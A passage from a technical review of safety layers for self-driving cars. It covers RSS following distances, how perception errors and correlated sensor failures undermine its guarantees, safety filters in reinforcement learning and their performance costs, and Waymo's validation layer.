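| Motorway example | 0.5 s | 3 m/s² | 5 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 58 m |
| Intel | 1 s | 3.5 m/s² | 4 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 116 m |
| *Temporal Logic Formalisation* | 0.6 s | 5 m/s² | 6 m/s² | 8 m/s² | 53 m |

Intel's gap is so large partly because it assumes the follower might accelerate before it brakes. Intel considered dropping this assumption when the car is not planning to accelerate, but kept it, partly because a car can speed up anyway, for example downhill.

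In *Efficiency performance and safety evaluation of the responsibility-sensitive safety* (2022), Hassanin, Wang and colleagues tested a similar change on 6,146 car-following episodes recorded on Shanghai motorways, including 223 near-crashes. They replaced the maximum acceleration with the car's own acceleration one time step earlier, and added a small gap for when the cars are stationary. They then combined both versions of RSS with two standard controllers.

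With the modified rule, the simulated cars drove faster and closer together, with smoother acceleration. RSS made at least 80% of the human drivers' near-crashes less severe. Hassanin and colleagues also measured the time to collision, which is how long the cars would take to touch if neither changed speed. For most of the near-crashes, one controller with the modified rule raised the average minimum time to collision from 1.65 to 4.08 seconds, and the other raised it from 1.53 to 3.44 seconds. These results are good evidence that the rule helps in the kinds of danger in the recordings. But the original proof covers a car that starts to accelerate just as the car ahead brakes, and the modified distance may be too short in that case.

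Other researchers derive the values from recorded driving. In *RSS Model Calibration and Evaluation for AV Driving Safety*, Huang, Elli and colleagues (2021) fitted the RSS values to data that included ordinary and dangerous driving, and evaluated the result on traffic in Los Angeles. Certad, Tschernuth and Olaverri-Monreal (2023) used the IEEE method to extract limits on how other road users move. *SafeCast* (2025), which predicts the paths of nearby vehicles, estimates braking and acceleration limits from their recent movements.

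Recent movements are a weak basis for a guarantee, although they can make a prediction more realistic. A driver who has braked gently for the past few seconds can still brake hard in the next one. IEEE defines behaviour as reasonably foreseeable if it is technically possible and has "a credible or measurable rate of occurrence", which can include very rare behaviour. Its review of earlier research found average walking speeds of about 1.5 m/s at crossings, but a maximum of 12.4 m/s for someone running across a junction. A pedestrian six metres from the car's path would reach it in about four seconds at the average speed and about half a second at the maximum.

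IEEE has since published guidance on choosing, updating and checking these values (IEEE, 2025), and in May 2026 it extended the standard to more situations and road users, according to its *May 2026 Status Report* (2026). Developers still need evidence about rare behaviour, which ordinary recordings seldom contain. Even if no leader had exceeded the assumed braking limit in 6,146 independent episodes, a developer could conclude with 95% confidence only that leaders exceed it in fewer than about one episode in 2,000.

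## What happens when the car misperceives the road

The following-distance proof assumes that the measured gap and speeds are correct. In a real car, these measurements come from a perception system made up largely of neural networks that nobody has verified. Separating the safety rules from the driving controller therefore frees the proof from depending on a learned controller, but it still depends on learned perception. This may be the most serious objection to the approach. Volk, Gamerdinger and colleagues point out in *A Comprehensive Safety Metric to Evaluate Perception in Autonomous Systems* (2020) that if perception does not detect the vehicle ahead, RSS cannot guarantee that the car won't hit it.

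### How an error passes through the rule

In the motorway example, both cars travel at 30 m/s and the safety layer starts responding when the gap falls below 58.35 metres. The table shows how perception errors change that distance, and the worst possible outcome if the lead car then brakes as hard as the rule allows.

| Error | Gap at which the response starts | Worst result |
|---|---|---|
| None | 58.35 m | No crash |
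| Leader's speed 10% too high | 46.5 m | Crash at 11 m/s (39 km/h) |
| Gap 10% too long | 53.0 m | Crash at 7 m/s (26 km/h) |
| Leader's speed 10% too low | 69.0 m | Needless braking |
| Leader missed | Never | Crash at 30 m/s (108 km/h) |
| False stationary car | 114.6 m from the false car | Needless braking |

The figure for the missed leader assumes that the car holds its speed from a gap of 58.35 metres. The driving controller might even accelerate, because the safety layer would not prevent this without detecting the leader.

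Perception errors of the same size can have opposite effects. Overestimating the distance or speed of the vehicle ahead may cause a crash, while underestimating them only makes the car too cautious. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* (2026) gives the example of a truck, where overestimating the distance is more dangerous than underestimating it.

Detecting an obstacle too late can still lead to a high-speed crash. At 30 m/s, the car needs 114.6 metres to guarantee that it stops behind a stationary vehicle. If perception first detects the vehicle at 80 metres, the car could still hit it at 18.6 m/s (67 km/h).

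Errors in estimated speed often start as a series of small position errors. If the estimated position of an oncoming car drifts by 0.3 metres every tenth of a second, its estimated speed is wrong by 3 m/s. *The missing link* (2021) describes how repeated errors of this kind, for example in rain or snow, could lead a self-driving car to turn left in front of oncoming traffic.

Detecting objects that aren't there mostly makes the ride slower and less comfortable. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* argues that needless braking causes no crash as long as the drivers behind keep a safe distance. Many drivers follow too closely, though, and could hit the car. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that hard braking for no reason can be dangerous at high speed, and they limit false alarms as well as missed objects.

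### Probably approximately correct sensing

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues allow for errors in perception by borrowing a term from machine learning theory, *probably approximately correct* (PAC). Suppose a function scores every action by how good it is in the true traffic situation. Perception is approximately correct if the action the car picks from its measurements scores at most ε (epsilon) below the best one. It is probably approximately correct if this happens with probability at least 1 − δ (delta). Developers can set several pairs of ε and δ, so that mild mistakes may happen fairly often but gross ones hardly ever.

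This definition measures an error by its effect on the driving, which depends on more than the error's size. If a car travelling at 30 m/s has a stopped vehicle 150 metres ahead in its lane, it must brake at 3 m/s² or more. If the vehicle is beside the road, the car can carry on. A position error of five metres is only 3.3% of the distance, but it can make a vehicle beside the road appear to be in the lane, or the reverse. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues therefore measure sideways positions as fractions of the lane width and lengthways positions as a percentage of the distance. If an error of a given size never changes an action's score by more than L times that size, keeping errors below ε/L is enough to meet the definition.

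PAC sensing concerns the quality of the ride and allows occasional failures of any kind. For safety, Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues set a stricter limit on two kinds of error. A *safety-critical miss* occurs when the perception system presents a dangerous situation as safe, and a *safety-critical ghost* occurs when it presents a safe situation as dangerous. Their target is less than one error of either kind per 10⁹ hours.

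Testing this directly would bring back the billion hours of driving that made road testing impractical. Their answer is to build three perception systems on different technologies and let the majority decide whether a situation is dangerous. Let p be the highest probability, for any of the systems, of a safety-critical miss in an hour, and also of a ghost. Assume that two systems fail together with a probability of at most c·p², where c is 1 if their failures are independent. Three pairs of systems could fail together, in two ways each, so the probability that the majority is wrong is at most

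6·c·p²

With c = 1, a result of 10⁻⁹ requires p to be about 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, or one failure in 77,000 hours. The claim that about 10⁵ hours of data can replace 10⁹ comes from this calculation. For 95% confidence, each system would need about 230,000 hours without a failure, which is still some 13,000 times fewer than testing the combination directly would take.

The data can also come from recordings. A parked lorry looks much the same whichever software is steering, so developers can test new perception software on old recordings. They can't do this with a new driving controller. The recordings remain a fair test only if nobody has tuned the software to them.

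### Separate cameras and radar-lidar

Most developers combine the data from all their sensors into one model of the surroundings. Mobileye's *True Redundancy* describes a different design, with one channel for cameras and another for radar and lidar. Each channel has to detect everything and build a complete model by itself. Mobileye built one development car that drives on cameras alone and another on radar and lidar alone. According to Mobileye's *AV safety demands true redundancy*, the car applies the RSS rules to each model separately. If one channel fails, the car can continue on the other.

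Mobileye says this reduces the data needed for validation from hundreds of millions of hours to tens of thousands. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* calculates that if each channel fails once in 10⁴ hours and the failures are independent, both fail together once in 10⁸ hours. The paper compares this with testing a single channel for 10⁷ hours, which it equates to 30 billion miles at 30 miles per hour. The correct figure is 300 million miles, so the saving is large but a hundred times smaller than the paper suggests.

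Multiplying the two failure rates does not determine what the car should do when the channels disagree. If it brakes whenever either channel reports a danger, it misses an object only if both channels miss it, but false alarms roughly double. If it brakes only when both report a danger, false alarms become very rare, but it misses any object that either channel misses. A third system can settle the disagreement.

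### Primary, Guardian and Fallback

Three systems can take a majority vote on a yes-or-no decision such as whether to brake, but not on the shape of a lane, because three estimates of a curve will never match exactly. For such cases, Mobileye uses a scheme called *Primary-Guardian-Fallback*. The Primary system produces an estimate or a driving plan, and the Guardian only checks whether it is valid. If the check fails, the car uses the output of the Fallback, a second complete system. The scheme resembles the Simplex architecture, but nobody has proved its Fallback safe, so the guarantee is statistical.

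Shashua and Shalev-Schwartz, in *Navigating The Path to Autonomous Mobility*, state that if each system fails independently with a probability of at most ε, the combination fails with a probability of order ε². The exact figure is easy to derive when all three probabilities equal ε. The result is wrong in three cases:

- The Primary is wrong and the Guardian accepts it: ε².
- The Primary is wrong, the Guardian rejects it and the Fallback is also wrong: ε²·(1 − ε).
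- The Primary is right, but the Guardian rejects it and the Fallback is wrong: ε²·(1 − ε).

The sum is

3ε² − 2ε³

A majority vote gives the same formula. With ε = 10⁻⁴, the combined error is about 3 × 10⁻⁸, more than 3,000 times lower than for one system.

Now suppose that 1% of each system's failures have a cause that makes all three fail at once. These shared failures happen with probability 0.01 × 10⁻⁴ = 10⁻⁶. The other 99% still contribute about 3 × 10⁻⁸, so the total is about 1.03 × 10⁻⁶, about 34 times as high as before.

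Improving each system helps much less when the systems share some failures. If each became ten times more reliable, the combined error would fall a hundredfold if failures were independent, but only about tenfold if 1% of them were shared. To reach a combined rate of 10⁻⁹ per hour, each system could fail once in 55,000 hours if failures were independent, but only once in about 10 million hours if 1% were shared. Most of the saving in test data would disappear.

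Whether 10⁻⁶ is good enough depends on the target. If ε is a rate per hour, it means one combined failure in a million hours. *Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* puts the human rate at one injury crash in about 50,000 hours, so the car would still do 20 times better even if every failure injured someone. That would meet the statistical part of the standard Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua set in 2024, which is to match human drivers, but miss the 2017 target of 10⁻⁹ by a factor of a thousand.

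### How independent are real failures?

Gottschalk, Rottmann and Saltagic (2021), in *Does Redundancy in AI Perception Systems Help*, express the problem as a correlation, ρ, which is 0 for independent failures and 1 for failures that always coincide. (This ρ has nothing to do with the response time in RSS.) Two systems that each fail with a small probability p fail together with a probability of about

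ρ·p + p²

With a correlation of only 0.01, adding the second system improves reliability by at most a factor of about 100, however small p is. The assumption behind the RSS figure can hide this limit. For p = 1.3 × 10⁻⁵, the same correlation makes the factor c almost 800.

The researchers then measured the correlation between pairs of neural networks that classified handwritten letters or small photographs, and found it was between 0.57 and 0.74. Using a different network design barely changed it, while separate training data reduced the correlation for letters from about 0.71 to 0.58. A special training method could reduce it to zero, but made the individual networks worse. Giving the networks different views of the same three-dimensional digit worked better, though the networks were still far from independent.

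These results show that separate development alone does not make errors independent. The results are weak evidence about cars, as Gottschalk and colleagues acknowledge, because a camera and a radar differ much more than two views of a digit do. The networks also got roughly a tenth to a third of the images wrong, far more than a usable driving system would.

Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues give physical reasons to expect sensor errors to be more independent on the road. Bad weather impairs cameras but hardly affects radar, while stray metal objects can cause errors in radar but not in cameras. Fog affects both cameras and lidar, but cameras tend to miss objects in fog while lidar tends to detect objects that aren't there. The car would also slow down in fog, which makes a false alarm less dangerous.

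Other causes can affect several sensors in the same way. *Methodology for an Analysis of Influencing Factors on 3D Object Detection Performance* (2024) cites earlier research that found reflective and transparent objects hazardous for both cameras and lidar. *Safety integrity framework for automated driving* (2025) treats the traffic situation as a possible common cause, since a stationary object may be harder for several sensors at once. Possenti, Cianca and colleagues (2026), in *Exteroceptive Sensor Faults in Autonomous Vehicles*, add software errors, poor calibration and combinations of faults. Voting can also fail, and according to *Contingency Planning for Safety-Critical Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), research on planning algorithms tends to neglect failures in the logic that switches between redundant systems.

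None of this research shows how often cameras, radar and lidar fail together on real roads. Possenti and colleagues note that public datasets of difficult conditions mostly cover weather and include few hardware, calibration or combined faults. Researchers can learn something from cases where sensors disagree, which *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) examines object by object, but these cases don't include objects that every sensor misses.

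Developers could measure the shared failures directly, but Gottschalk and colleagues calculate that demonstrating a low enough correlation requires about as many examples as testing the whole system. Developers who want to avoid 10⁹ hours of testing therefore have to justify independence partly by engineering argument. The physical differences between sensors make a large gain in reliability plausible, but the full gain calculated by multiplying their failure rates remains an assumption.

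### Which errors matter

*Sensors, Safety Models and A System-Level Approach* proposes counting a perception error only if it could stop the car from following the safety rule. Missing an object 50 metres off the side of the road doesn't count, because the car would have done nothing differently had it detected the object. This is a better standard than common test scores, which measure how many objects a system finds and how accurately it places them. Under those scores, missing a car on a distant side street can count as much as missing one directly ahead.

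Volk and colleagues turn this idea into a score. They predict how the car and every real object will move during the time the car needs to brake to a stop, plus 10%. At 30 m/s with braking of 5 m/s², that is 6.6 seconds. An undetected object is safety-critical if, at any point in the prediction, it is closer to the car than its RSS distance. The score falls according to how badly a collision would injure people, and a single missed object that would probably lead to a death reduces it to zero.

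*EPSM* (2025) scores object and lane detection together, and found safety-critical errors that conventional scores had missed. *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures how hard an error would make the car brake or steer. In one recorded scene, the detector missed a car in the same lane for 38 frames. Braking to avoid that car would have required at least 10 m/s², the highest value the method reports, but a gentle sideways acceleration of 0.5 m/s² would also have worked. A false object in the scene would have required braking of only 1.46 m/s², but it lasted 24 frames and would have reduced the car's speed by 17.5 m/s in total.

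Developers can also train perception systems to avoid the most harmful errors. *Safety-Aligned 3D Object Detection* reports that such training improved both ordinary accuracy and the detection of safety-critical objects, and reduced collisions in end-to-end models. These methods need recordings in which the true positions of objects are known, so they can improve a system before it drives but cannot detect when it misses a car on the road.

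### Monitors and safety margins

A *perception monitor* checks for signs of unreliable perception while the car is driving. It might detect a blocked camera, heavy rain or a disagreement between sensors, and make the car slow down or hand over to its fallback controller. The monitor has to act quickly. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025), which proposes a monitor based on fuzzy logic, gives the example of a car approaching a stopped vehicle. The software that follows objects from frame to frame loses the vehicle after nine missed detections in a row, and five more misses make a crash unavoidable.

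Successive frames are nearly identical, so whatever hides a vehicle in one frame will probably hide it in the next. This makes 14 misses in a row far more likely than the 10⁻¹⁴ probability that would result if each frame had an independent 10% chance of a miss. A monitor that only waits for perception to correct itself would therefore offer little protection.

Possenti and colleagues released a toolkit for testing monitors. It adds 94 kinds of artificial fault to recorded data, at four levels of severity. They also explain that combining sensors cannot replace monitoring, because the combination may hide a faulty sensor without identifying it.

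Small measurement errors are easier to deal with, because engineers can include them in the proof. If the measured gap is never wrong by more than 1 metre, and the leader's measured speed by more than 1 m/s, the safety layer can subtract these amounts from the measurements before applying the rule. In the motorway example, this raises the minimum measured gap from 58.35 to 63 metres. The original proof still applies, because the true situation is never worse than the one in the calculation.

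The margins grow with distance. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues consider an accuracy of 10 centimetres at 150 metres unrealistic for reasonably priced sensors, but 10%, or 15 metres, achievable. With a 10% error, a car at 30 m/s would have to start responding to a stationary vehicle at a measured distance of 126 metres instead of 114.6.

Such a proof needs a limit that the error never exceeds. If engineers know only how the errors are distributed, they can choose a limit that is very likely to hold, but the guarantee becomes probabilistic. The adaptive shields described earlier take this approach. Such a margin can't account for a car that the system fails to detect, because there is no measurement to correct.

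### Hidden road users

Even perfect sensors cannot detect a child behind a parked van. The fourth RSS rule requires extra care where something blocks the view, but deciding how much is difficult. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues first consider the most cautious policy, which assumes that every hidden place contains a vehicle moving at the worst possible speed. Under this policy, a car waiting beside a building at a junction could never pull out, because a fast enough vehicle might always be approaching.

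RSS instead lets the car assume that hidden road users keep within certain speeds. The limits depend on the road and on who has priority. In the earlier junction example, a driver with priority takes a second to react and should not have to brake harder than 2 m/s². If a building hides all but 43 metres of the main road, the car may pull out only if it can assume that no hidden driver is going faster than about 11 m/s (41 km/h). The car must also keep to reasonable speeds where other people may be unable to see it.

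For a child behind a parked vehicle, the limit determines how fast the car may drive. Let t be the time between the child coming into view and reaching the car's path. A car that holds its speed v for the response time ρ and then brakes at b needs v·ρ + v²/(2·b) metres to stop. If the child appears further ahead than that, the car can stop. If the child appears closer than v·t, the front of the car has already gone past when the child reaches its path. No dangerous distances remain between the two if

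v ≤ 2·b·(t − ρ)

With ρ = 0.5 s and b = 5 m/s², the highest safe speeds are:

| Child's distance from the car's path when first visible | Walking at 1.5 m/s | Running at 2.8 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 m | 5 m/s (18 km/h) | 0.4 m/s (1.3 km/h) |
| 3 m | 15 m/s (54 km/h) | 5.7 m/s (21 km/h) |

The top row shows why people dispute the assumed speed. Allowing for a running child would bring traffic almost to a halt beside every parked van, but a guarantee that allows only for a walking child doesn't cover a running one. Moving further from the parked vehicles helps a lot because it gives the car more time. At 17 mph (7.6 m/s), the speed of Waymo's robotaxi before it hit the child in Santa Monica, a car with these values needs the child to be visible for about 1.3 seconds, during which a child running at 2.8 m/s covers 3.5 metres.

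One vehicle can also hide another, as in the cut-out described earlier, where the leader swerves and reveals a stationary car. RSS lets the follower assume that the leader is keeping a safe distance from whatever is in front of it. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that there are still no collisions if all road users follow the rules. But if the leader breaks them, the follower may hit the stationary car, even though neither of those two cars has broken a rule.

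## What the safety layer costs in performance

Even with perfect perception, a safety layer sometimes brakes when no crash was coming, because its proof has to cover the worst case. A car that did this constantly would be safe but nearly useless. Whether a heavily optimised driving controller can coexist with a small guarantee therefore depends partly on how much performance the car loses, which can take several forms:

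- The car drives more slowly, so trips take longer.
- The layer rejects commands that were safe.
- Passengers feel hard braking and sudden changes in acceleration.
- Other vehicles have to slow down. *Safe Reinforcement Learning on Autonomous Vehicles* (2019), which trained a car to handle intersections, measured this by how much the other traffic braked.
- The car stops safely but never arrives.

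A simple measure of permissiveness is the share of time the driving controller operates the car. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) uses it to compare rules for switching to a fallback controller. One popular rule simulates the driving controller a few seconds ahead and switches if the simulation ends in a crash, which can be too late. At 30 m/s, a rule that simulates two seconds ahead switches only 60 metres from a stationary vehicle, but the car needs 90 metres to stop when braking at 5 m/s².

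Switching at the edge of the recoverable region is safe but can be stricter than necessary. If the only fallback is braking in lane, the safety layer may brake for a parked van that the untrusted controller was about to steer round. Miller and colleagues used reinforcement learning to find better moments to switch. In most of their simulated scenarios, the untrusted controller stayed in control for significantly more of the time.

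### When a loss is unavoidable

A safety layer only restricts which commands the car can carry out, so it cannot improve on the best possible driving without it. Real controllers don't drive that well. If the layer mostly removes their mistakes, it improves performance, because a crash also ends the trip. If the controller was already safe, the layer either has no effect or makes performance worse.

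*Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (Oh et al., 2025) proves that a learner behind one kind of safety filter can match the long-run performance of the best safe controller. This *perfect filter* changes a command only if the command would take the vehicle out of the largest possible set of safe states. It never changes the best safe controller's commands, so a learner that trains behind the filter can still find that controller. The filtered driving is safe whatever the learner commands, so it can't score higher than the best safe controller.

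In one test, a simulated wheeled robot had to reach a goal or circle a point without hitting anything. One filter accepted a command only if a simulation showed that the robot could still stop safely afterwards. The robot had no safety violations during training, and its final scores matched or beat those of robots trained without a filter.

The theorem does not measure the performance lost to cautious assumptions, because both controllers it compares must obey them. In the motorway example, a controller trained behind an RSS layer can learn to drive well at 58 metres, but it cannot follow at 15 metres however much it is trained, even when that distance would be enough. Computing the largest safe set is also impractical for city traffic, so real filters are stricter than a perfect one.

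### Training with and without the layer

Suppose a driving controller has learned to follow 30 metres behind other cars at 30 m/s. Engineers then add a safety layer that requires a gap of 48.75 metres to hold that speed and 58.35 metres to accelerate. The layer overrides the controller's repeated commands to close the gap, so the car may alternate between speeding up and slowing down. Researchers call this *chattering*.

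In *Safety Filtering While Training*, Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2024) compared ways to keep a safety filter from degrading a controller's performance, using small drones in simulation and in flight. When they added the filter only after training, the drones followed their paths poorly. Training with the filter made the flight smoother and more accurate, took less practice and eliminated safety violations during training.

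But as with the shields described earlier, a controller trained this way may never learn to output safe commands itself. If it always outputs full acceleration and the filter always reduces this to the safe maximum, the car drives exactly as if the controller had output that maximum, and the controller gets the same score. The car then spends much of its time at the edge of the control envelope, where brakes weaker than the proof assumes are most likely to matter.

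A penalty for corrections can reduce this reliance. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues found that a penalty proportional to the square of the correction worked best. If the filter changes braking from 2 m/s² to 2.5 m/s², the correction is 0.5 m/s². A correction of 2 m/s² is four times as large, so its penalty is sixteen times as large. However, a large penalty can make the controller too cautious. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Advantage-Based Intervention* (2021), larger penalties made a simulated running robot safer but lowered its score. In the video-game test by Fulton and colleagues, penalties lowered the score without improving safety.

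Experiments on driving tasks mostly agree that training with the layer helps:

- In *Safe Reinforcement Learning with a Predictive Safety Filter* (2025), a simulated drifting car learned faster and scored higher with a filter, which made fewer corrections as training went on.
- *Safety Filtering for Reinforcement Learning-based Adaptive Cruise Control* (2023) compared a filter with a penalty for unsafe driving. With the penalty alone, the learner avoided collisions only after enough training.
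- Xu and Alrifaee (2026), in *Beyond Safety Filtering*, used the condition from a control barrier function only as a training penalty. At a simulated intersection, their vehicles scored higher than vehicles trained with simpler penalties for getting too close. Nothing checked their commands while driving, so this is a measured improvement with no guarantee.

A filter can also protect a controller that was trained without it. In *A Real-Time Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filter for Motion Planning* (2025), an undertrained network hit the road boundary in all four simulated scenarios, with averages ranging from 7 to 28.6 collisions, but never hit it when the filter was on. These collision counts don't show whether the car otherwise drove well.

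*Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning with Formally Verified Exploration* (Anderson, Verma and colleagues, 2020) tested whether a shield should change as the controller learns. Its software repeatedly writes a simple controller that imitates the network, proves it safe and uses it as the new fallback. One of the ten tasks was to follow a car as closely as possible without hitting it. Two learners without shields averaged 4 and 673 safety violations per training run, and their final controllers still crashed into the lead car. With a fixed shield, the car slowed down earliest. With an updated shield, it closed the gap faster and braked later, still without crashing. The updated shield clearly beat the fixed one on four of the ten tasks. The proofs cover a hand-built model of each task over a limited time.

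Many end-to-end driving networks learn by imitating people rather than by trial and error, so developers can't simply put a filter into their training. *Intervention-Robust VLA* (2026) proposes collecting more varied human demonstrations for robots, so that the network is less likely to be in an unfamiliar situation after a correction.

### Five rules on a trained driver

Patiño Idarraga, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Herding End-to-End Autonomous Driving via Neuro-Symbolic Safety Guards*, attached a filter to TFv6, a finished end-to-end driving network, without retraining it. The rules limit the throttle, brake and steering to prevent five things:

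1. hitting an obstacle on the planned path, using a stopping distance similar to that of RSS;
2. speeding;
3. running a red light;
4. failing to yield to a pedestrian;
5. steering too sharply for the car's speed.

They tested it in the CARLA simulator on 100 pairs of short routes, running each three times. Both routes in a pair contain the same hazard on the same road, but one uses familiar objects and layouts and the other unfamiliar ones. The driving score measures progress along the route, reduced for each violation.

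| | Familiar, no guard | Familiar, guard | Unfamiliar, no guard | Unfamiliar, guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 93.3% | 92.3% | 70.7% | 81.3% |
| Driving score | 90.2 | 86.7 | 79.5 | 80.0 |

The reported 15% rise in task success is the relative increase from 70.7% to 81.3%. With the guard, there were about 32 more successes in 300 runs on unfamiliar routes and about three fewer on familiar ones. The drop on familiar routes could easily be chance. The figures without the guard come from a public leaderboard instead of new runs, so differences between the set-ups could have contributed to these changes.

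On the unfamiliar routes, collisions with pedestrians fell from 6.3% of runs to 3.0%, and collisions with other vehicles from 4.7% to 3.3%. But the guard also raised the share of runs in which the car drove too slowly from 72.3% to 92.0%, and more runs timed out. In one case the network steered into the oncoming lane, and the guard could only stop the car and wait.

Whether the guard is worth having depends on the measure. In a mixture of these familiar and unfamiliar hazards, the guard would raise the car's success rate if at least 9% of the hazards were unfamiliar. It would raise the driving score only if at least about 88% were unfamiliar, because that score penalises slow driving as well as crashes.

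These results are measured reductions in crashes and don't prove that crashes cannot happen. The stopping-distance calculation omits the acceleration that RSS includes during the response time, and the guard gets most of its information from the network it supervises. The guard also uses radar independently of the network, and the radar detected a wall that the network had misclassified as open road.

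### A filter that follows the controller's confidence

Most filters restrict the driving controller equally on familiar and unfamiliar roads. In *Confidence-Modulated Safety Filtering for End-to-End Policies*, Borquez and Fisac (2026) instead limit how much of the remaining safety margin the car may use up at each step, from 8% when confidence in the controller is low to 55% when it is high. To estimate confidence, a second network compresses and reconstructs the sensor readings. Poor reconstruction lowers the estimate, because it suggests that the readings are unlike those in the controller's training.

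A small simulated racing car was trained on gentle left-hand corners and tested on three tracks with much sharper ones, including right turns. Each method controlled the car for 60 laps with the grip that the filter assumed and 60 on a more slippery surface that the filter had no information about.

| Filter | Crashes, expected grip | Lap time | Crashes, slippery | Lap time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
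| None | 45 | 23.6 s | 60 | – |
| Always cautious | 0 | 31.4 s | 0 | 31.3 s |
| Always permissive | 0 | 30.4 s | 10 | 31.9 s |
| Varies with confidence | 0 | 30.2 s | 0 | 30.8 s |

Most of the lost time comes from using any filter. The three filters made completed laps 28% to 33% slower than those of the unfiltered car, whose speed was the reason it needed a filter. Varying the caution saved only about a second compared with constant caution. The comparison with the unfiltered car is rough, because it finished only 15 laps and they may have been on the easiest track.

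With the expected grip, the filter's theory predicts zero crashes at every setting. The theory guarantees nothing on the slippery surface, where the only evidence is sixty clean laps. Even if the laps were independent, that result is compatible with a crash rate of up to about 5% per lap. The confidence estimate also cannot detect a loss of grip. It helped because the sharp corners were both unfamiliar to the controller and dangerous when slippery. On a familiar corner that had iced over, confidence would probably stay high and the filter would be too permissive.

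### Editing a controller where it can recover

In *Recoverability policy editing for closed-loop safety in autonomous driving*, Guan and Li (2026) leave a trained network unchanged unless it would eventually crash the car and the car can still return to a situation the network handles safely. A second network then adjusts the planned path until the car has recovered.

The tests used 1,708 simulated scenarios from nuPlan, a collection of recorded city driving. With the original network in control, the car hit something or left the road in 244 of them.

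| | Original | Edited | Retrained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe among the 244 unsafe scenarios | 0 | 117 | 111 |
| Safe among the 1,464 safe scenarios | 1,464 | 1,451 | 871 |
| Unsafe in total | 244 | 140 | 726 |

The retrained version is the same network after ordinary reinforcement learning on the scenarios it had failed. It fixed almost as many failures as the edited version but caused hundreds of new ones. Guan and Li say that editing reduced safety incidents by 48%, but the reduction is 43% when the 13 scenarios that became unsafe after editing are included.

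The safety layer had very little effect on performance in ordinary driving. In scenarios that were already safe, the second network was active 1.2% of the time, and the average scores for comfort, efficiency and rule-following changed by less than half a point out of 100.

In one scene, the car was slowing for a red light when another vehicle pulled into its path. With the original network, the car braked harder and crashed. With the edited network, it sped up from 7.3 to 8.2 m/s and got past with about half a metre to spare, so a fallback that can only brake may miss some ways of avoiding a crash.

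Guan and Li prove that the car stays safe after any disturbance that leaves it able to recover. The proof assumes exact knowledge of the situations from which the car can recover, but the tested system estimated these with neural networks. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the tested system, and the 140 remaining failures don't contradict it. The method also lacks one advantage of a separate safety layer. Its estimates and corrections both depend on the original network, so developers would have to train both again if they replaced that network.

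### Finishing the trip

Tsai and Hariri's monitor, which checks whether a car can still complete its mission, also worked with a learned controller. In 36 simulated runs per method with faulty route commands, a trained network completed 28% of its missions on its own, 25% with a Simplex layer that checked only driving safety, and 75% with the broader monitor.

With a rule-based planner, extending the monitor's prediction from one step ahead to four reduced its fallback use from about 17 times per run to about five and raised mission completion from 52% to 72%, because the monitor intervened while the car could still recover. In separate runs without faults, the monitor rejected between 1% and 11% of good commands, depending on how far ahead it predicted.

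The fallback controller was a bigger problem than late detection. It had been active in all 30 failed runs that Tsai and Hariri analysed, and 24 of those runs involved a failure of basic driving safety. The monitor predicts only a few steps ahead and its predictions come with no proof, so the higher completion rate is also a measured result rather than a guaranteed one.

### Effects on traffic

A following distance that costs one car very little can still reduce how many cars a road carries. If every car is five metres long and drives at 30 m/s, the gap determines the flow in each lane:

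| Rule | Gap | Vehicles per hour |
|---|---|---|
| RSS with the values of *Temporal Logic Formalisation* | 53 m | 1,860 |
| RSS with the motorway example's values | 58 m | 1,700 |
| Two-second rule | 60 m | 1,660 |
| RSS with Intel's values | 116 m | 890 |

RSS can allow slightly more traffic than the two-second rule or only about half as much, depending on the assumed response time, acceleration and braking.

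These figures assume steady traffic with no lane changes. If another car moves into the middle of a 58.35-metre gap at the same speed, it leaves about 27 metres to the car behind. Under the strict rule, the car behind must then brake at 5 m/s² for almost a second, which slows it from 108 to about 91 km/h. Most human drivers would probably only ease off the accelerator. Once the full gap is restored, the car has lost only about one second, so the discomfort and the effect on vehicles behind it may matter more than the delay.

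In their 2022 simulations, Hassanin and colleagues found that a less cautious version of RSS let cars drive faster and closer together. Each simulation included only one following car, so the results cannot show how braking spreads through a line of traffic.

In *Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Xu, Sayed and Alrifaee (2026) tested many vehicles together, using a barrier function instead of RSS. Their filter checks whether all the vehicles could still brake to a stop without touching. It models each vehicle as a rectangle because the circles used in many filters are too wide for narrow lanes and can bring traffic to a standstill. They used the barrier function as a training signal, as a filter during deployment and as a filter during further training on new roads.

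Xu and colleagues compared their simulated vehicles with recordings of 1,264 human-driven vehicles at a roundabout. The simulated vehicles had no collisions, and their median travel time was 14% shorter than that of the human drivers. They also prove that the filter always has a safe command available, but only if the vehicles move as the model predicts and all of them cooperate by sharing their positions, speeds and routes without delay. A robotaxi could not rely on this cooperation among human drivers.

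## How robotaxi and car makers divide the work

Companies that put self-driving cars on the road also separate driving from checking, but they publish much less detail than researchers do. They usually explain what their neural networks do and mention a separate check without giving its exact limits.

### Waymo's validation layer

Neural networks do almost all the driving in Waymo's robotaxis. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes a *foundation model*, a large general-purpose network that the company adapts to several tasks. One part turns camera, lidar and radar data into a list of objects and their properties. Another part, trained with Google's Gemini model, interprets unusual scenes, such as a vehicle on fire ahead when the lane is clear. A third part, the decoder, uses both outputs to predict what other road users will do and generate paths for the car.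 The full model is too big to run in a car, so Waymo trains smaller networks to imitate it.

According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), a separate layer in the car compares every proposed path with physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a path breaks a limit or risks a collision. This is close to the division between a driving controller and a safety layer, but Waymo calls the layer itself "AI-based" and says it uses techniques such as reinforcement learning.

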